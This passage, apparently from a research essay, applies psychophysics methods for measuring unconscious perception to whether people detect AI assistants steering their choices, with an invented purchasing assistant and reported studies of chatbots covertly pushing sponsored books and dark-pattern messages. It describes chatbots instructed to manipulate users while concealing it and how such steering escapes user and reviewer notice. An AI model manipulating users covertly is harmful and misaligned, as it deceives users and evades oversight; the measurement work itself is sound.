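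The team also recorded brain activity, because many researchers sort such recordings into "seen" and "unseen" trials to compare conscious with unconscious processing. When participants are cautious about reporting that they saw something, fairly strong signals end up among the "unseen" trials, which makes unconscious processing look more powerful than it is.

Most consciousness researchers doubt that such fines change what participants experience. In a survey that Fahrenfort and colleagues cite, about two thirds did not think that shifts due to rewards and penalties involve changes in conscious perception.

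### Holender's doubts and the search for a lower threshold

In a 1986 review, Daniel Holender examined the evidence that people can grasp the meaning of words without being aware of them. Greenwald (1995) calls the review influential and reports that it judged the evidence unsatisfactory. Other reviewers considered the same findings conclusive, according to *Unconscious processes*. The reviewers disagreed about what the experiments needed to show.

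Holender objected that Cheesman and Merikle measured the objective threshold trial by trial but measured the subjective one by asking participants, after a block of trials, how well they had done. This difference in method could have produced the gap between the thresholds. Later experiments by Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler supported the objection. When they measured both thresholds on every trial and removed response bias, the gap shrank to between two and four milliseconds of exposure. Holender also argued that people who cannot read a word may consciously see a letter or two and make an informed guess.

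In 2004 Snodgrass, Bernat and Shevrin tried to strengthen the case for unconscious perception with a stricter test. They distinguished identifying a stimulus (which word was it?) from detecting it (was there a word at all?). If all perception is conscious, people should be able to detect a word before they can identify it, and identify it before its meaning affects them. The word's effects should also grow steadily as it becomes easier to see.

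Snodgrass and colleagues collected experiments that seemed to break both rules. In some of them, words affected people who could not even detect them, and the effect weakened or reversed as the words became slightly more visible. The researchers proposed that unconscious influences exist but conscious ones override them, so the unconscious ones appear reliably only when people do no better than chance at detecting the words, not just at identifying them.

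Holender and Katia Duscherer replied that they saw little evidence for this, although they thought the method far superior to using the subjective threshold. In their own experiments, hidden numbers had no effect on people who could not classify them, and the effect grew with d′. They proposed that perception is always conscious, and that what others call unconscious perception is perception under high uncertainty. But they accepted that a few of the experiments would be good evidence if other researchers could repeat them with strictly measured thresholds.

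### Is chance performance too much to ask?

The objective standard avoids the criterion problem, but it may count unaware people as aware. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, argue that chance performance should not be equated with lack of awareness, and that people's reports are a valid measure of awareness. In an experiment they describe, people told shapes apart equally well under two timings of a mask, but reported seeing the shape about 10% more often under one of them. This shows that performance and reports can diverge, but not that experience differed, since a shift in criterion could have the same result.

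Better evidence comes from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing things that they can locate or detect when they have to guess. These patients might see faintly and be reluctant to say so. Michel's *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes how Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997 with a patient known as G.Y. Signal detection theory uses a person's d′ on yes-or-no questions to predict how well they will pick the right one of two options. People with normal sight matched the prediction, but G.Y. did better on the forced choices than predicted. Because d′ already accounts for reluctance to say yes, reluctance alone cannot explain the gap, provided that the theory's assumptions hold for a damaged visual system.

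Unconscious perception has been harder to demonstrate in healthy people. In 2015 Peters and Lau, in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, showed participants two brief displays, each followed by a mask. Participants had to say whether the striped patch in each display tilted left or right, and to bet on the answer they felt surer of. They didn't know that some displays contained no patch. A person who perceives the tilt unconsciously should judge it correctly more often than chance but bet at random, because a display with a patch feels the same to them as one without. Peters and Lau found no such people. Participants who could judge the tilt also tended to bet on the display with the patch.

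Michel accepts the data but not the conclusion that the perception was conscious. Participants could bet well just by noticing that something greyish had appeared, but they had to pick up its tilt to judge it, and they may have done that unconsciously. He uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for the inference that people who were aware of something were aware of the feature that guided their choice. Researchers can make the same mistake with the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Many count trials rated at its second level, a "brief glimpse", as conscious, although that rating means a feeling that something appeared, without any specific content. In one study, participants often reported a glimpse when they could tell the stimuli apart no better than chance.

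Michel argues that if healthy people perceive things unconsciously, the usual methods will underestimate it, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they do. The methods that Fahrenfort and colleagues criticise overestimate unconscious perception. A study can make both mistakes, by counting vague impressions as awareness and cautious denials as unawareness.

### When a change in criterion is a change in experience

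A change in what people perceive can alter c and leave d′ the same, so c does not measure only how people choose to answer. Michel shows this with an example from earlier work by Witt and colleagues. Participants see lines that are either 5 or 7 centimetres long and answer "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6. The experimenter then adds inward-pointing tails to the ends, which make every line look shorter (the Müller-Lyer illusion). Participants now answer "short" more often for both kinds of line. Their d′ stays the same and their c changes, just as they would if participants saw the lines correctly but had come to prefer answering "short".

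Other evidence can sometimes separate the two explanations. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues shifted people's criterion either with the illusion or by paying more for one answer than for the other. Only the illusion affected how participants reproduced the length of a line. Michel thinks this "new criterion problem" has no general solution, but that researchers can often solve it in a particular case.

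The same doubt applies to Benk and Miller's finding that AI recommendations lowered people's criterion (c) for saying that a theme was present in a set of words. Their data on c cannot show whether the recommendations made participants readier to say yes or made the theme seem more present.

### Unaware, but still a person perceiving?

Even a perfect test of unawareness might not settle whether people perceive things unconsciously. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), the philosophers Phillips and Block disagree about whether supposed cases of unconscious perception involve perception by the person at all. Phillips holds that many denials of awareness reflect caution about reporting it, and that where awareness does seem to be absent, the visual system may be responding in a way the person cannot use in deciding what to do. *Unconscious perception reconsidered* presents this as a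 dilemma, because criteria strict enough to guarantee that a state is unconscious undermine the reasons for attributing it to the person.

Block's favourite counterexample is an experiment with erotic pictures. Researchers showed a nude on one side and a scrambled nude on the other to just one of each participant's eyes. Flickering coloured patterns shown to the other eye hid both pictures. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a difference between left and right. They then briefly showed a tilted pattern on one side and tested how accurately participants judged the tilt, since people judge it better where they are paying attention. The hidden nudes attracted or repelled attention roughly in line with participants' sexual preferences. Block concludes that the participants themselves perceived the nudes, because the effect depended on what they like. Phillips answers that pupils also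 widen in line with sexual preference, and that a shift of attention could be just as automatic.

Neither persuaded the other, although Block conceded that another group of experiments he had relied on had inadequate controls. Phillips ended by calling the consensus in favour of unconscious perception "grounded in faith as opposed to fact". Block thought Phillips's objections were ad hoc, with a different one for each experiment.

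Much of this does not affect whether people were influenced. If hidden pictures change where people look, the pictures have influenced them, whether or not that counts as perception. But Phillips's distinction matters for oversight, because lingering on steered sentences does not help a reviewer who cannot use that reaction to decide what to flag.

### Where the dispute stands

Jimenez and colleagues reviewed studies of whether people can discriminate a stimulus before it is strong enough for them to report seeing it. Some studies find that they can, some find the reverse, and some find that the two thresholds coincide. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. They consider the older view, that discrimination comes first and reporting later as a stimulus gets stronger, too simple.

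In a recent experiment, Prieto and colleagues collected a forced choice and a report of awareness for the same hidden stimulus on every trial. When converted into d′, the two measures had similar values and correlated strongly. This fits Kunimoto and colleagues' finding that most of the gap between the two measures disappears when researchers measure both thresholds in the same way and allow for bias. The blindsight patient G.Y. remains a reason to think the gap is sometimes real.

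None of this establishes which measure is right. Fahrenfort and colleagues, who strongly criticize subjective reports, also note that objective measures presuppose a "gold standard of seeing" that doesn't exist, and that they leave out the experience that "consciousness" is supposed to refer to. But researchers don't need to agree on what consciousness is to study AI influence. They can measure both what people can tell and what people say they noticed, and state which of the two a claim is about.

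### Both standards applied to the purchasing assistant

The experiments above used flashes, masks and lines, so applying their standards to conversations with the purchasing assistant is an inference. Suppose the company can set the assistant to steer users faintly, mildly or strongly. After buying, users say whether they noticed any steering. They then see their own conversation next to a neutral one and have to pick the steered one. The numbers in this example are invented.

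| Steering | Extra purchases from the favoured supplier | Users who say they noticed steering | Users who pick the steered conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 3 points | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 6 points | 0% | 65% |
| Strong | 10 points | 20% | 80% |

Faint steering is undetected under both standards. Mild steering is undetected only under the subjective standard, because users say they noticed nothing but choose better than chance. Strong steering is detected under both standards for users as a group, although four in five of them still say they noticed nothing.

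The term "objective threshold" is used in two senses. Bermúdez and colleagues, following Still and Still, use it for the level at which a stimulus begins to affect behaviour, while Eriksen's successors use it for the level at which people can detect the stimulus. Faint steering in the table is above the threshold in the first sense, because it shifts purchases by three points, but it is not above the threshold in the second. A statement that a technique works "above the objective threshold" could therefore mean that people can detect it or only that it has an effect.

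Researchers can apply the subjective standard to one buyer after one purchase, but they need many choices to apply the objective standard, because anyone can pick the right conversation by luck. If 65 of 100 buyers choose correctly, 30 may have recognised the steering while the other 70 guessed, or all 100 may have had a slight inkling of it. One choice from each buyer can't distinguish these cases, so a group result above chance doesn't show that any particular buyer was aware.

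Both standards can be applied to reviewers, because they read many transcripts. By the objective standard, reviewer A can detect the steering. Reviewer C flags 20% of steered and 20% of neutral transcripts, so C cannot detect it, assuming a forced-choice test confirms this. By the subjective standard, both reviewers are unaware of the steering in the 80% of steered transcripts that they do not flag. Taken at face value, C's reports would count as awareness of the steering in the other 20%, although C flags neutral transcripts just as often.

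It also matters what people are aware of. If the steering version writes longer answers, users might pick it out by length without realising that it favours a supplier. By Michel's reasoning, their success would show that they noticed something, but not that they noticed the steering. It would be better to ask users which of the two conversations favours a particular supplier. Similarly, a buyer who says that the assistant "seemed a bit off" has not necessarily noticed that it was selling something.

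The subjective standard protects buyers when they actually shop, because no one shows them a neutral conversation for comparison. A buyer who believes the advice is impartial has no reason to discount it. Similarly, Cheesman and Merikle's participants could not make use of words that they denied seeing. Under the objective standard, an operator could call mild steering "detectable" because of the 65% figure, even though no buyer noticed it.

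The objective standard keeps influence from counting as undetected only because people are cautious about reporting it. If a company fines its reviewers for false alarms, they will report less steering, as Fahrenfort and colleagues' participants reported fewer squares, and more of it will count as unnoticed. A banner warning that "this assistant may be biased" could lead users to report more steering, in neutral and steered conversations alike. Neither the fines nor the banner would change how well people can tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

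## What would prove that an influence was real and yet undetectable?

In the invented example, faint steering raises purchases by three percentage points, although users do no better than chance at picking out the steered conversation. In a real study, both figures would be estimates. The researcher would need an indirect measure to show that the steering changed what people bought, and a direct measure to show that they could not detect it. Inability to detect the steering is much harder to establish, because a test that is too small may miss a real ability to do so.

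### Measuring influence and detection in the same people

Suppose the company randomly gives each user either the steering version of the assistant or the neutral one. The indirect measure is the difference between the two groups' purchases. Without random assignment, a difference might only mean that people who already liked the supplier were more likely to use the steering version. For the direct measure, the company asks the same users a question after they buy, such as "Did the assistant favour one supplier?" The share who answer yes is the hit rate in the steering group and the false-alarm rate in the neutral group.

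The question used to test whether people detected an influence has to be about whatever produces it. According to *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*, a discussion of experiments with hidden images, the task that measures influence and the task that measures detection should use identical stimuli and differ only in their instructions. If an assistant steers users by mentioning late deliveries only for rival firms, users who find nothing odd about its tone may still have noticed the steering.

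The psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle pointed out that even a well-chosen question may not show whether an influence is unconscious. A score of zero on the direct measure proves that it is only if the measure captures everything relevant that people are aware of, and a score above zero shows awareness only if the measure captures nothing but awareness.

Both assumptions can fail with the purchasing assistant. A user may remember the remarks about late deliveries but answer no because they took them for honest advice. Another user may have noticed nothing, but know from the researcher which supplier the steering version favours, and guess yes because they bought from that supplier. If everyone answered this way, 60% of the steered users and 50% of the others would say yes, and the result would suggest that users had some ability to detect the steering.

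If researchers compare the two measures, they need only the weaker assumption that the direct measure, users' answers, is at least as sensitive to what users are aware of as the indirect one, their purchases. If purchases still distinguish the two versions of the assistant better than the answers do, awareness alone cannot explain the purchases. The evidence would be stronger still if some change to the assistant, such as gentler wording, both increased purchases from the favoured supplier and made the steering harder to spot.

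### What a small test can rule out

Researchers often infer that people were unaware of something because the people tested detected it at a rate "not significantly above chance". Guessing could plausibly have produced that result, but in a small test, so could a real but modest ability to detect it.

If users detect nothing and say yes half the time, the standard error of d′ is about √(π/n), where n is the number of users of each version. Each group's share of yes answers has a variance of 1/(4n). Near 50%, z changes about √(2π), or 2.5, times as fast as the share, so the variance of z is about 2π/(4n), or π/(2n). Since d′ is the difference between the two groups' z values, its variance is twice that, or π/n.

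With 100 users of each version, the standard error of d′ is 0.18 and the 95% interval is about ±0.35. An observed d′ of zero is therefore compatible with users who could pick the steered conversation from a pair 60% of the time. With 1,000 users of each version, the interval narrows to about ±0.11 and that figure falls to 53%.

These are favourable figures. If users are cautious and only 10% of each group say yes, the interval with 100 users of each version widens to ±0.47. The formula also assumes that every answer is independent, but a researcher usually learns less about reviewers in general from 1,000 answers by ten reviewers than from 1,000 answers by different people.

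Tests too small to detect awareness reliably have misled research on unconscious learning. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies in which participants search for a letter T among several Ls. Some layouts recur, and participants learn to find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards they try to recognise the recurring layouts, or to guess where the T would be. In 78.5% of the analyses, participants did not score significantly above chance on these awareness tests, and researchers usually concluded that the learning was unconscious.

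If participants had been unaware, about 5% of the tests should have reached significance by chance, but 21.5% did. The median sample was 16 people, which gives about a 21% chance of a significant result for an effect of the average size found in these tests. That is almost exactly the observed share. Researchers would have needed 84 people for an 80% chance.

Even when Vadillo and colleagues removed every significant result, the remaining tests together showed awareness above chance. Journals' preference for significant results doesn't explain this well, because it should have produced more significant results in the smaller, noisier tests, and these had fewer. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, but the pooled scores show only that participants as a group knew something about the layouts, not that this knowledge made them faster.

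### Comparing influence with detection

A researcher can say that an influence exceeds people's ability to detect it only after measuring both on the same scale. The assistant's strong steering raises purchases from the favoured supplier from 50% to 60%. If we treat each such purchase as a "flag", the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, which gives a d′ of z(0.60) − z(0.50), or 0.25. This d′ measures how well a purchase reveals which version of the assistant the buyer used.

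Suppose that users' answers to the direct question give a d′ of zero. With 100 users of each version, the interval for detection reaches 0.35, which is above the influence of 0.25. This test could not show that influence exceeded detection, even if the company knew the influence exactly from millions of purchases. With 1,000 users of each version, the difference between influence and detection is 0.25, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.41, so the study can show that influence is greater. If users really detect nothing, and the errors in the two measures are unrelated, a study needs about 770 users of each version to have an 80% chance of showing this.

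Most studies of unconscious effects never directly compared influence with detection. Researchers tested whether the influence differed from zero and, separately, whether detection did. When only the influence was significant, they inferred that it was greater than detection. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, call this supposed result an "indirect-task advantage" and explain why the inference fails.

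They illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Girls weigh slightly less than boys on average, but the two distributions overlap so much that someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight is right only about 55% of the time. This is a d′ of 0.25, the same as for the assistant's influence. But with 3,000 babies of each sex, the difference between the average weights is unmistakable. An experimenter who compared this difference with the poor guesses might conclude that the scales provided more information about sex than the guessers had, although both results come from the same weights.

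Ten Brinke and colleagues made this mistake in a study of lie detection. Participants who watched videos of suspects could not tell who was lying (they were right 49.6% of the time). They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest", each preceded by a brief, masked picture of a suspect. They sorted faster when the picture matched the word, and the researchers concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Franz and von Luxburg later used the reaction times to classify the suspects. Their classifications were right 50.6% of the time, not significantly better than the participants' own judgements.

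Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of a 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues. Participants decided whether a visible number was larger or smaller than five, just after a masked number had appeared for about 42 milliseconds. They responded 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five. To express this effect as a d′, the researchers labelled the faster half of each person's trials "same side" and the slower half "different sides", then checked the labels against the actual numbers. This gave a d′ of 0.25, compared with 0.26 when participants tried to classify the masked number directly.

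Performance on the direct task was clearly above chance with all 24 participants. When Meyen and colleagues kept only seven participants and 112 trials each, as in one of the original awareness tests, performance was no longer significantly above chance, even though d′ was slightly higher, at 0.31. The small sample may therefore explain the original finding that people could not detect the numbers.

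They then reanalysed 15 influential studies that had claimed an indirect-task advantage in 44 comparisons. Only eight comparisons showed a significant advantage, 35 were inconclusive, and one showed the opposite. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 16 brain-imaging studies, with brain activity as the indirect measure. It found an advantage in eight of 80 conditions and the opposite in two.

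Chance alone should produce fewer than eight significant advantages in either set, so a few of the effects may be real. But both teams chose assumptions that favoured finding an advantage, and several of the original studies had flaws that also favoured finding one. Yaron et al. (2025) describe the field as moving back towards a narrower view of what people process unconsciously.

### Selecting the people who noticed nothing

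When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often drop the people who scored above chance on the awareness test and look for an influence among the rest. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows that the remaining people may still have been aware, because of regression to the mean. People who score very low on an imperfect test are partly unlucky, so on average their true ability is higher than their score.

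A made-up case shows how this could affect the purchasing assistant. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 steered users notice the steering, and that it works only on them. All 200 buy from the favoured supplier, while the other 800 split evenly, so 60% of the whole group buy from it. A quarter of those who noticed forget about it and answer no when asked. The company looks only at the 850 users who said no. Of these, 450 (53%) bought from the favoured supplier, compared with 50% for the neutral version. The steering therefore appears to have influenced people who didn't notice it, even though it worked only on people who did.

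Shanks simulated 200 people whose reaction times and awareness scores both depended on the same underlying knowledge, plus random error. The average person responded 101 milliseconds faster because of that knowledge. Those who scored at or below chance on awareness still responded 64 milliseconds faster, although the simulation contained no unconscious knowledge.

In an earlier experiment with the letter-search task, 14 of 40 participants scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test, yet were 116 milliseconds faster at finding the T in recurring layouts. If they had been unaware, they should have done just as badly on the second half. Instead, nine improved and two got worse, and their average rose by eight percentage points, to above chance.

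Shanks also examined a well-known study by Sklar and colleagues, which seemed to show that people can do subtraction unconsciously. In the experiment he reanalysed, 34 of 42 participants scored above chance on the awareness test. The researchers excluded 25 people and found an effect of about 15 milliseconds in the other 17. Regression to the mean predicts a smaller effect, but its prediction falls just inside the 95% interval. The experiment therefore can't rule out regression as the whole explanation, but it also doesn't show that the effect was conscious.

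According to Shanks, the best remedy is to measure awareness twice, for instance with the odd and even questions of one test. Researchers can use one half to select people who seem unaware and the other half to check whether they really are. For studies with only one measure, he suggests calculating how large an influence regression alone would produce and testing whether the observed influence is larger. *Progressing, not regressing* (2023) objects that this tests whether the relationship between awareness and influence departs from a straight line, not whether any influence is unconscious.

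Some researchers instead keep only the individual trials on which participants said they saw nothing. Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, objects that this ignores response bias. He recommends varying visibility and studying how the influence changes with it. For the assistant, that would mean testing several strengths of steering on all users, including those who notice it.

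### How to show that detection is low

No finite study can show that d′ is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is probably below some level. The simplest way is to report an upper bound, as a developer might by saying that users' d′ for the steering is below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Readers can then judge whether that is low enough.

In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest d′ that would still count as practically undetectable before collecting data. The test succeeds only if the data rule out anything larger. A study with too few users will therefore usually fail, whereas under the standard approach a small study makes it easier to report that nobody noticed. If the limit is 0.2 and users truly detect nothing, a study needs about 490 users of each version for an 80% chance of success.

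Bayes factors instead compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here, one hypothesis is that users cannot detect the steering at all, and the other is that they can detect it to some degree. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence and one above 10 is strong. The researcher first has to specify what "some degree" means. The Bayes factors in the table are for an observed d′ of zero. They assume that if users can detect the steering, there is about a two-thirds chance that their d′ is below 0.5, with smaller values more likely than larger ones.

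| Users of each version | 95% upper bound on d′ | Passes an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2? | Bayes factor in favour of no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | No | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | Yes | 9 |

If the researcher expected weaker detection, with a two-thirds chance of a d′ below 0.2, the factors would fall to 1.5 and 3.7. Researchers who report a Bayes factor should therefore state the alternative hypothesis they used. Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the letter-search studies. Most favoured no awareness, though none of these did so strongly, while some of the others strongly favoured awareness.

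Average detection can also be low even if a few people detect the steering easily. If 8% of users recognise with certainty which version they have, while everyone else guesses at random, the overall d′ is only 0.2. Anyone who claims that steering is undetectable to users should therefore specify whether they mean the average user or nearly all users.

How low detection has to be also depends on the claim. Critics who say a company's assistant bypasses users' awareness would have to show that the assistant's influence exceeds detection. If they say only that users can't be relied on to catch the influence, they need to show that it is real and that detection is below a stated limit. Steering that shifts purchases by one percentage point has a d′ of about 0.025. This effect might never measurably exceed detection, but across millions of users it would still change many purchases without most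 users noticing.

### Can strict standards hide real effects?

Some researchers think these requirements are too strict. Greenwald and others developed a method that plots each person's influence score against their detection score and estimates how much influence remains where detection is zero. Merikle and Reingold criticised the method in 1998, and Greenwald and Draine (1998) replied that their critics' view of what such research can conclude was "extreme". The method keeps everyone's data, but error in the detection scores flattens the fitted line, which can make influence appear at zero detection when there is none.

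A more common objection is that the direct comparison has too little statistical power. This is a fair criticism if anyone takes the reanalyses as proof that unconscious effects don't exist. By Meyen and colleagues' own calculation, the data from the 1998 number experiment had only a 46% chance of revealing an advantage of the size they considered plausible. Most of their 35 inconclusive comparisons don't settle the question either way. But as Streicher and colleagues reply, low power is a reason to collect more data, especially on awareness, not to return to a faulty inference. Collecting awareness data is also cheap compared with brain scans.

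*Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, by Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment that met the strict standard. Participants identified the direction of a visible arrow that followed a barely visible one. The researchers trained all six participants thoroughly in the awareness task, because untrained people may score at chance if they misunderstand it or give up. Each participant completed at least 3,360 trials of each task, and the researchers kept collecting data until most of the Bayes factors were above 10 or below 0.1. Three of the six participants showed an indirect-task advantage when the second arrow followed very quickly.

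This is good evidence that such effects exist, if the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the other task. It also suggests that group averages can mislead, because the hidden arrow affected all six participants similarly, but their awareness of it varied widely.

Research on AI systems can't easily copy this design. A buyer who answers thousands of questions about whether an assistant is steering them will soon learn what to look for. Researchers can instead ask many buyers one question each, but their conclusions then apply only to groups. The comparison can also be too strict for conversations, because users who infer the steering from their own purchases score as high on detection as on influence. Researchers should therefore ask about the conversation before the purchase, or at least before naming the supplier.

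### Priming studies as evidence about AI

Writers on AI sometimes cite psychological experiments to argue that AI systems could control people through subliminal influence. In *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (Replication Index, August 2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack criticises a paper on AI negotiation agents for doing this. The paper cites a 1996 study by Bargh and colleagues in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The paper does not mention that Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2012 with a larger sample and automatic timing.

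Schimmack adds that subliminal persuasion has never proved a powerful way to change important consumer choices. An older meta-analysis of subliminal advertising found a correlation of .059 with what people chose. In a choice that people would otherwise split evenly, that corresponds to a shift of about six percentage points, a larger effect than the correlation seems to suggest. His stronger argument is that later positive results hold only under narrow conditions and are not robust even then, so nobody knows when, if ever, such techniques work.

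Schimmack considers open persuasion a more realistic danger. An AI agent can learn which arguments appeal to a particular person, flatter them, create urgency or leave out inconvenient facts, all in messages that the person reads. This is a good reason not to use priming studies as evidence of what AI systems can do. But Schimmack describes such persuasion as operating "in full awareness", and a person who is aware of a message may not notice how it is steering them.

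## How often do people notice when an AI system is steering them?

In experiments with chatbots that steer people's choices, most participants say they noticed nothing. However, researchers have mostly measured whether people report steering, not whether they can detect it when they have to guess. Few of the studies include conversations without steering, so it is often unclear whether the participants who reported it had detected it or were just suspicious of chatbots.

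### Shoppers and sponsored books

In early 2026 Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant searched a catalogue of about 5,500 titles and picked one to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but kept the catalogue's description of every book. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books and never to reveal this. A third chatbot did the same while trying not to arouse suspicion. A fourth also pushed the books, but participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on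 each one.

After choosing, participants answered questions about their experience, then said whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. The d′ and c in the table compare each persuasive version with the neutral one.

| Chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
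| Neutral | 26.8% | 10.7% | | |
| Persuasive | 61.2% | 22.3% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Persuasive, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | no matching comparison | |

Salvi and colleagues do not calculate d′, but the neutral chatbot provides a reasonable false-alarm rate. The rate is imperfect because placing the sponsored book first is a mild form of steering, and participants chose sponsored books slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. Still, only 37.6% of the books that suspicious users of the neutral chatbot picked out were sponsored, compared with 80.1% for the persuasive chatbot, so most suspicions about the neutral chatbot look like false alarms. If a few were correct, the true d′ values are somewhat higher than those in the table.

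With a d′ of 0.48, a person who saw a persuasive and a neutral conversation side by side would be expected to pick the persuasive one about 63% of the time. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.27 to 0.69, so people could detect the persuasion, but only weakly. The value of c shows that they were also reluctant to report bias. All participants had agreed beforehand to take part in studies that involve deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers would be.

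For the concealed version, the interval for d′ is about −0.03 to 0.41. Participants may have detected nothing, or they may have been able to pick the persuasive conversation from a pair up to 61% of the time. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is also less reliable because the concealed chatbot was tested in the second experiment, about two weeks after the neutral one.

Salvi and colleagues call the concealed influence "nearly invisible" because "detection accuracy" was below 10%. To get this figure, they took the share of each participant's picked books that really were sponsored, gave a zero to everyone who said they noticed no bias, and averaged over all participants. The figure therefore combines people's willingness to say they noticed bias with their ability to name the right books, so it is neither a hit rate nor a measure of sensitivity. Among those who said they noticed bias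 in the concealed version, 68% of the books they picked out were sponsored.

### Did the influence exceed what shoppers noticed?

Salvi and colleagues describe "a wide zone of undetected manipulation" because far more people chose sponsored books than detected the steering. But many people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised the share of people who chose sponsored books by 34 percentage points, and the concealed one raised it by 14.

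The claim still holds for the persuasive chatbot after this correction. At least 34 in 100 users chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion, and 22 in 100 said they noticed any bias. Even if everyone who noticed bias had also been swayed, about 12 in 100 users would have been swayed and said they noticed none.

The more demanding comparison, which puts influence and noticing on the same scale, gives a similar result. If we count each choice of a sponsored book as a flag, the persuasive chatbot's influence has a d′ of 0.90, compared with 0.48 for noticing. The difference is 0.42, with an interval from about 0.14 to 0.70 if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced people more than they noticed, provided the question about bias captured everything relevant they were aware of.

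The evidence is weaker for the concealed chatbot, even though it is described as nearly invisible. The d′ for its influence is 0.38, only about 0.2 above the d′ for noticing, and the interval for the difference includes zero. Concealment made the steering harder to notice but also less effective, and 400 people per group are too few to show that influence still exceeded noticing.

These figures also call for caution because they are all based on what people report, which tests only the subjective standard. Salvi and colleagues asked only the 399 participants who reported bias to say which books the chatbot favoured. Some of the other 1,613 might have guessed well, because the conversations contained visible cues. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books, and the concealed chatbot's were 29 words longer. Asking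 everyone this question would have tested the objective standard with almost no extra effort.

The word "bias" may also have lowered the share of participants who reported noticing the steering. Participants who used the labelled chatbot had read a warning that it would promote certain books and had seen the labels throughout, yet 60% said they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. They may also not have thought of a clearly marked advertisement as bias. If so, some of those who answered no in the other groups may also have noticed the sales pressure without calling it bias.

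### Flagging messages during a conversation

Asking people at the end whether they were steered may make them suspicious, and some may have forgotten what they noticed. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) let people report steering as it happened. Their 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation on social media. They could click a small flag beside each of the chatbot's messages if it seemed to contain a "dark pattern", a tactic that steers users against their interests.

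Each participant received 28 messages, ten of which were scripted to include a dark pattern. In those ten, the chatbot was meant to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human memories or feelings, slip in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encourage something harmful. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

One group of thirty participants had no protection. Two other groups of thirty first read a briefing on dark patterns, and participants in one of them also wrote their own examples. The last two groups got live warnings from a cartoon dog that barked whenever a language model classified a message as a dark pattern. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

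Four in five participants flagged none of the ten scripted messages. The unprotected group flagged about 11 of its 300 messages (3.7%), and the groups with a briefing flagged about 10%. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant, but with thirty people in each group, the study could have missed small or moderate effects.

These figures are hit rates. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often participants flagged the 18 neutral messages, so a low flagging rate is compatible with different values of d′. If the unprotected group also flagged 3.7% of the neutral messages, its d′ was zero. If it flagged only one in 200, its d′ was about 0.8, higher than for the persuasive bookselling chatbot.

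The study does allow d′ and c to be calculated for two of the researchers, who judged a random sample of 150 messages without knowing which ones the script had marked as dark patterns. Each recognised 45 of the 51 scripted dark patterns and flagged 2 of the 99 neutral messages, which gives a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about 0.4. The researchers knew the five categories, read one exchange at a time and had nothing else to do, whereas the participants were busy planning a trip. The same messages could therefore be obvious to a prepared reviewer but rarely reported by users.

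In at least one group, the flags did not measure what people had noticed. The participants who had to answer the dog's warnings in writing flagged only 2 of 300 scripted messages, the lowest rate of any group. The dog had barked at almost nine in ten of those messages. In those cases, participants had just read and answered a warning, so they must have known that something might be wrong. They may have disagreed with the warning, or seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had already flagged.

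After both tasks, participants also rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The group averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.6, with no significant differences. The group with dismissable warnings had the lowest average, although its members had each seen about thirteen warnings. This suggests that many of them did not believe the warnings, or did not consider the messages dark patterns even after reading them.

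Poonsiriwong and colleagues examined which personal characteristics correlated with noticing dark patterns. People who were better at telling true news from false flagged slightly more dark patterns (a correlation of 0.19), but they followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. People who trusted AI more followed the suggestions more often (0.22) and reported fewer dark patterns afterwards (−0.33). But the researchers measured trust after the conversations, so a participant may have trusted AI more because the chatbot had seemed honest.

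### Earlier tests of hidden objectives

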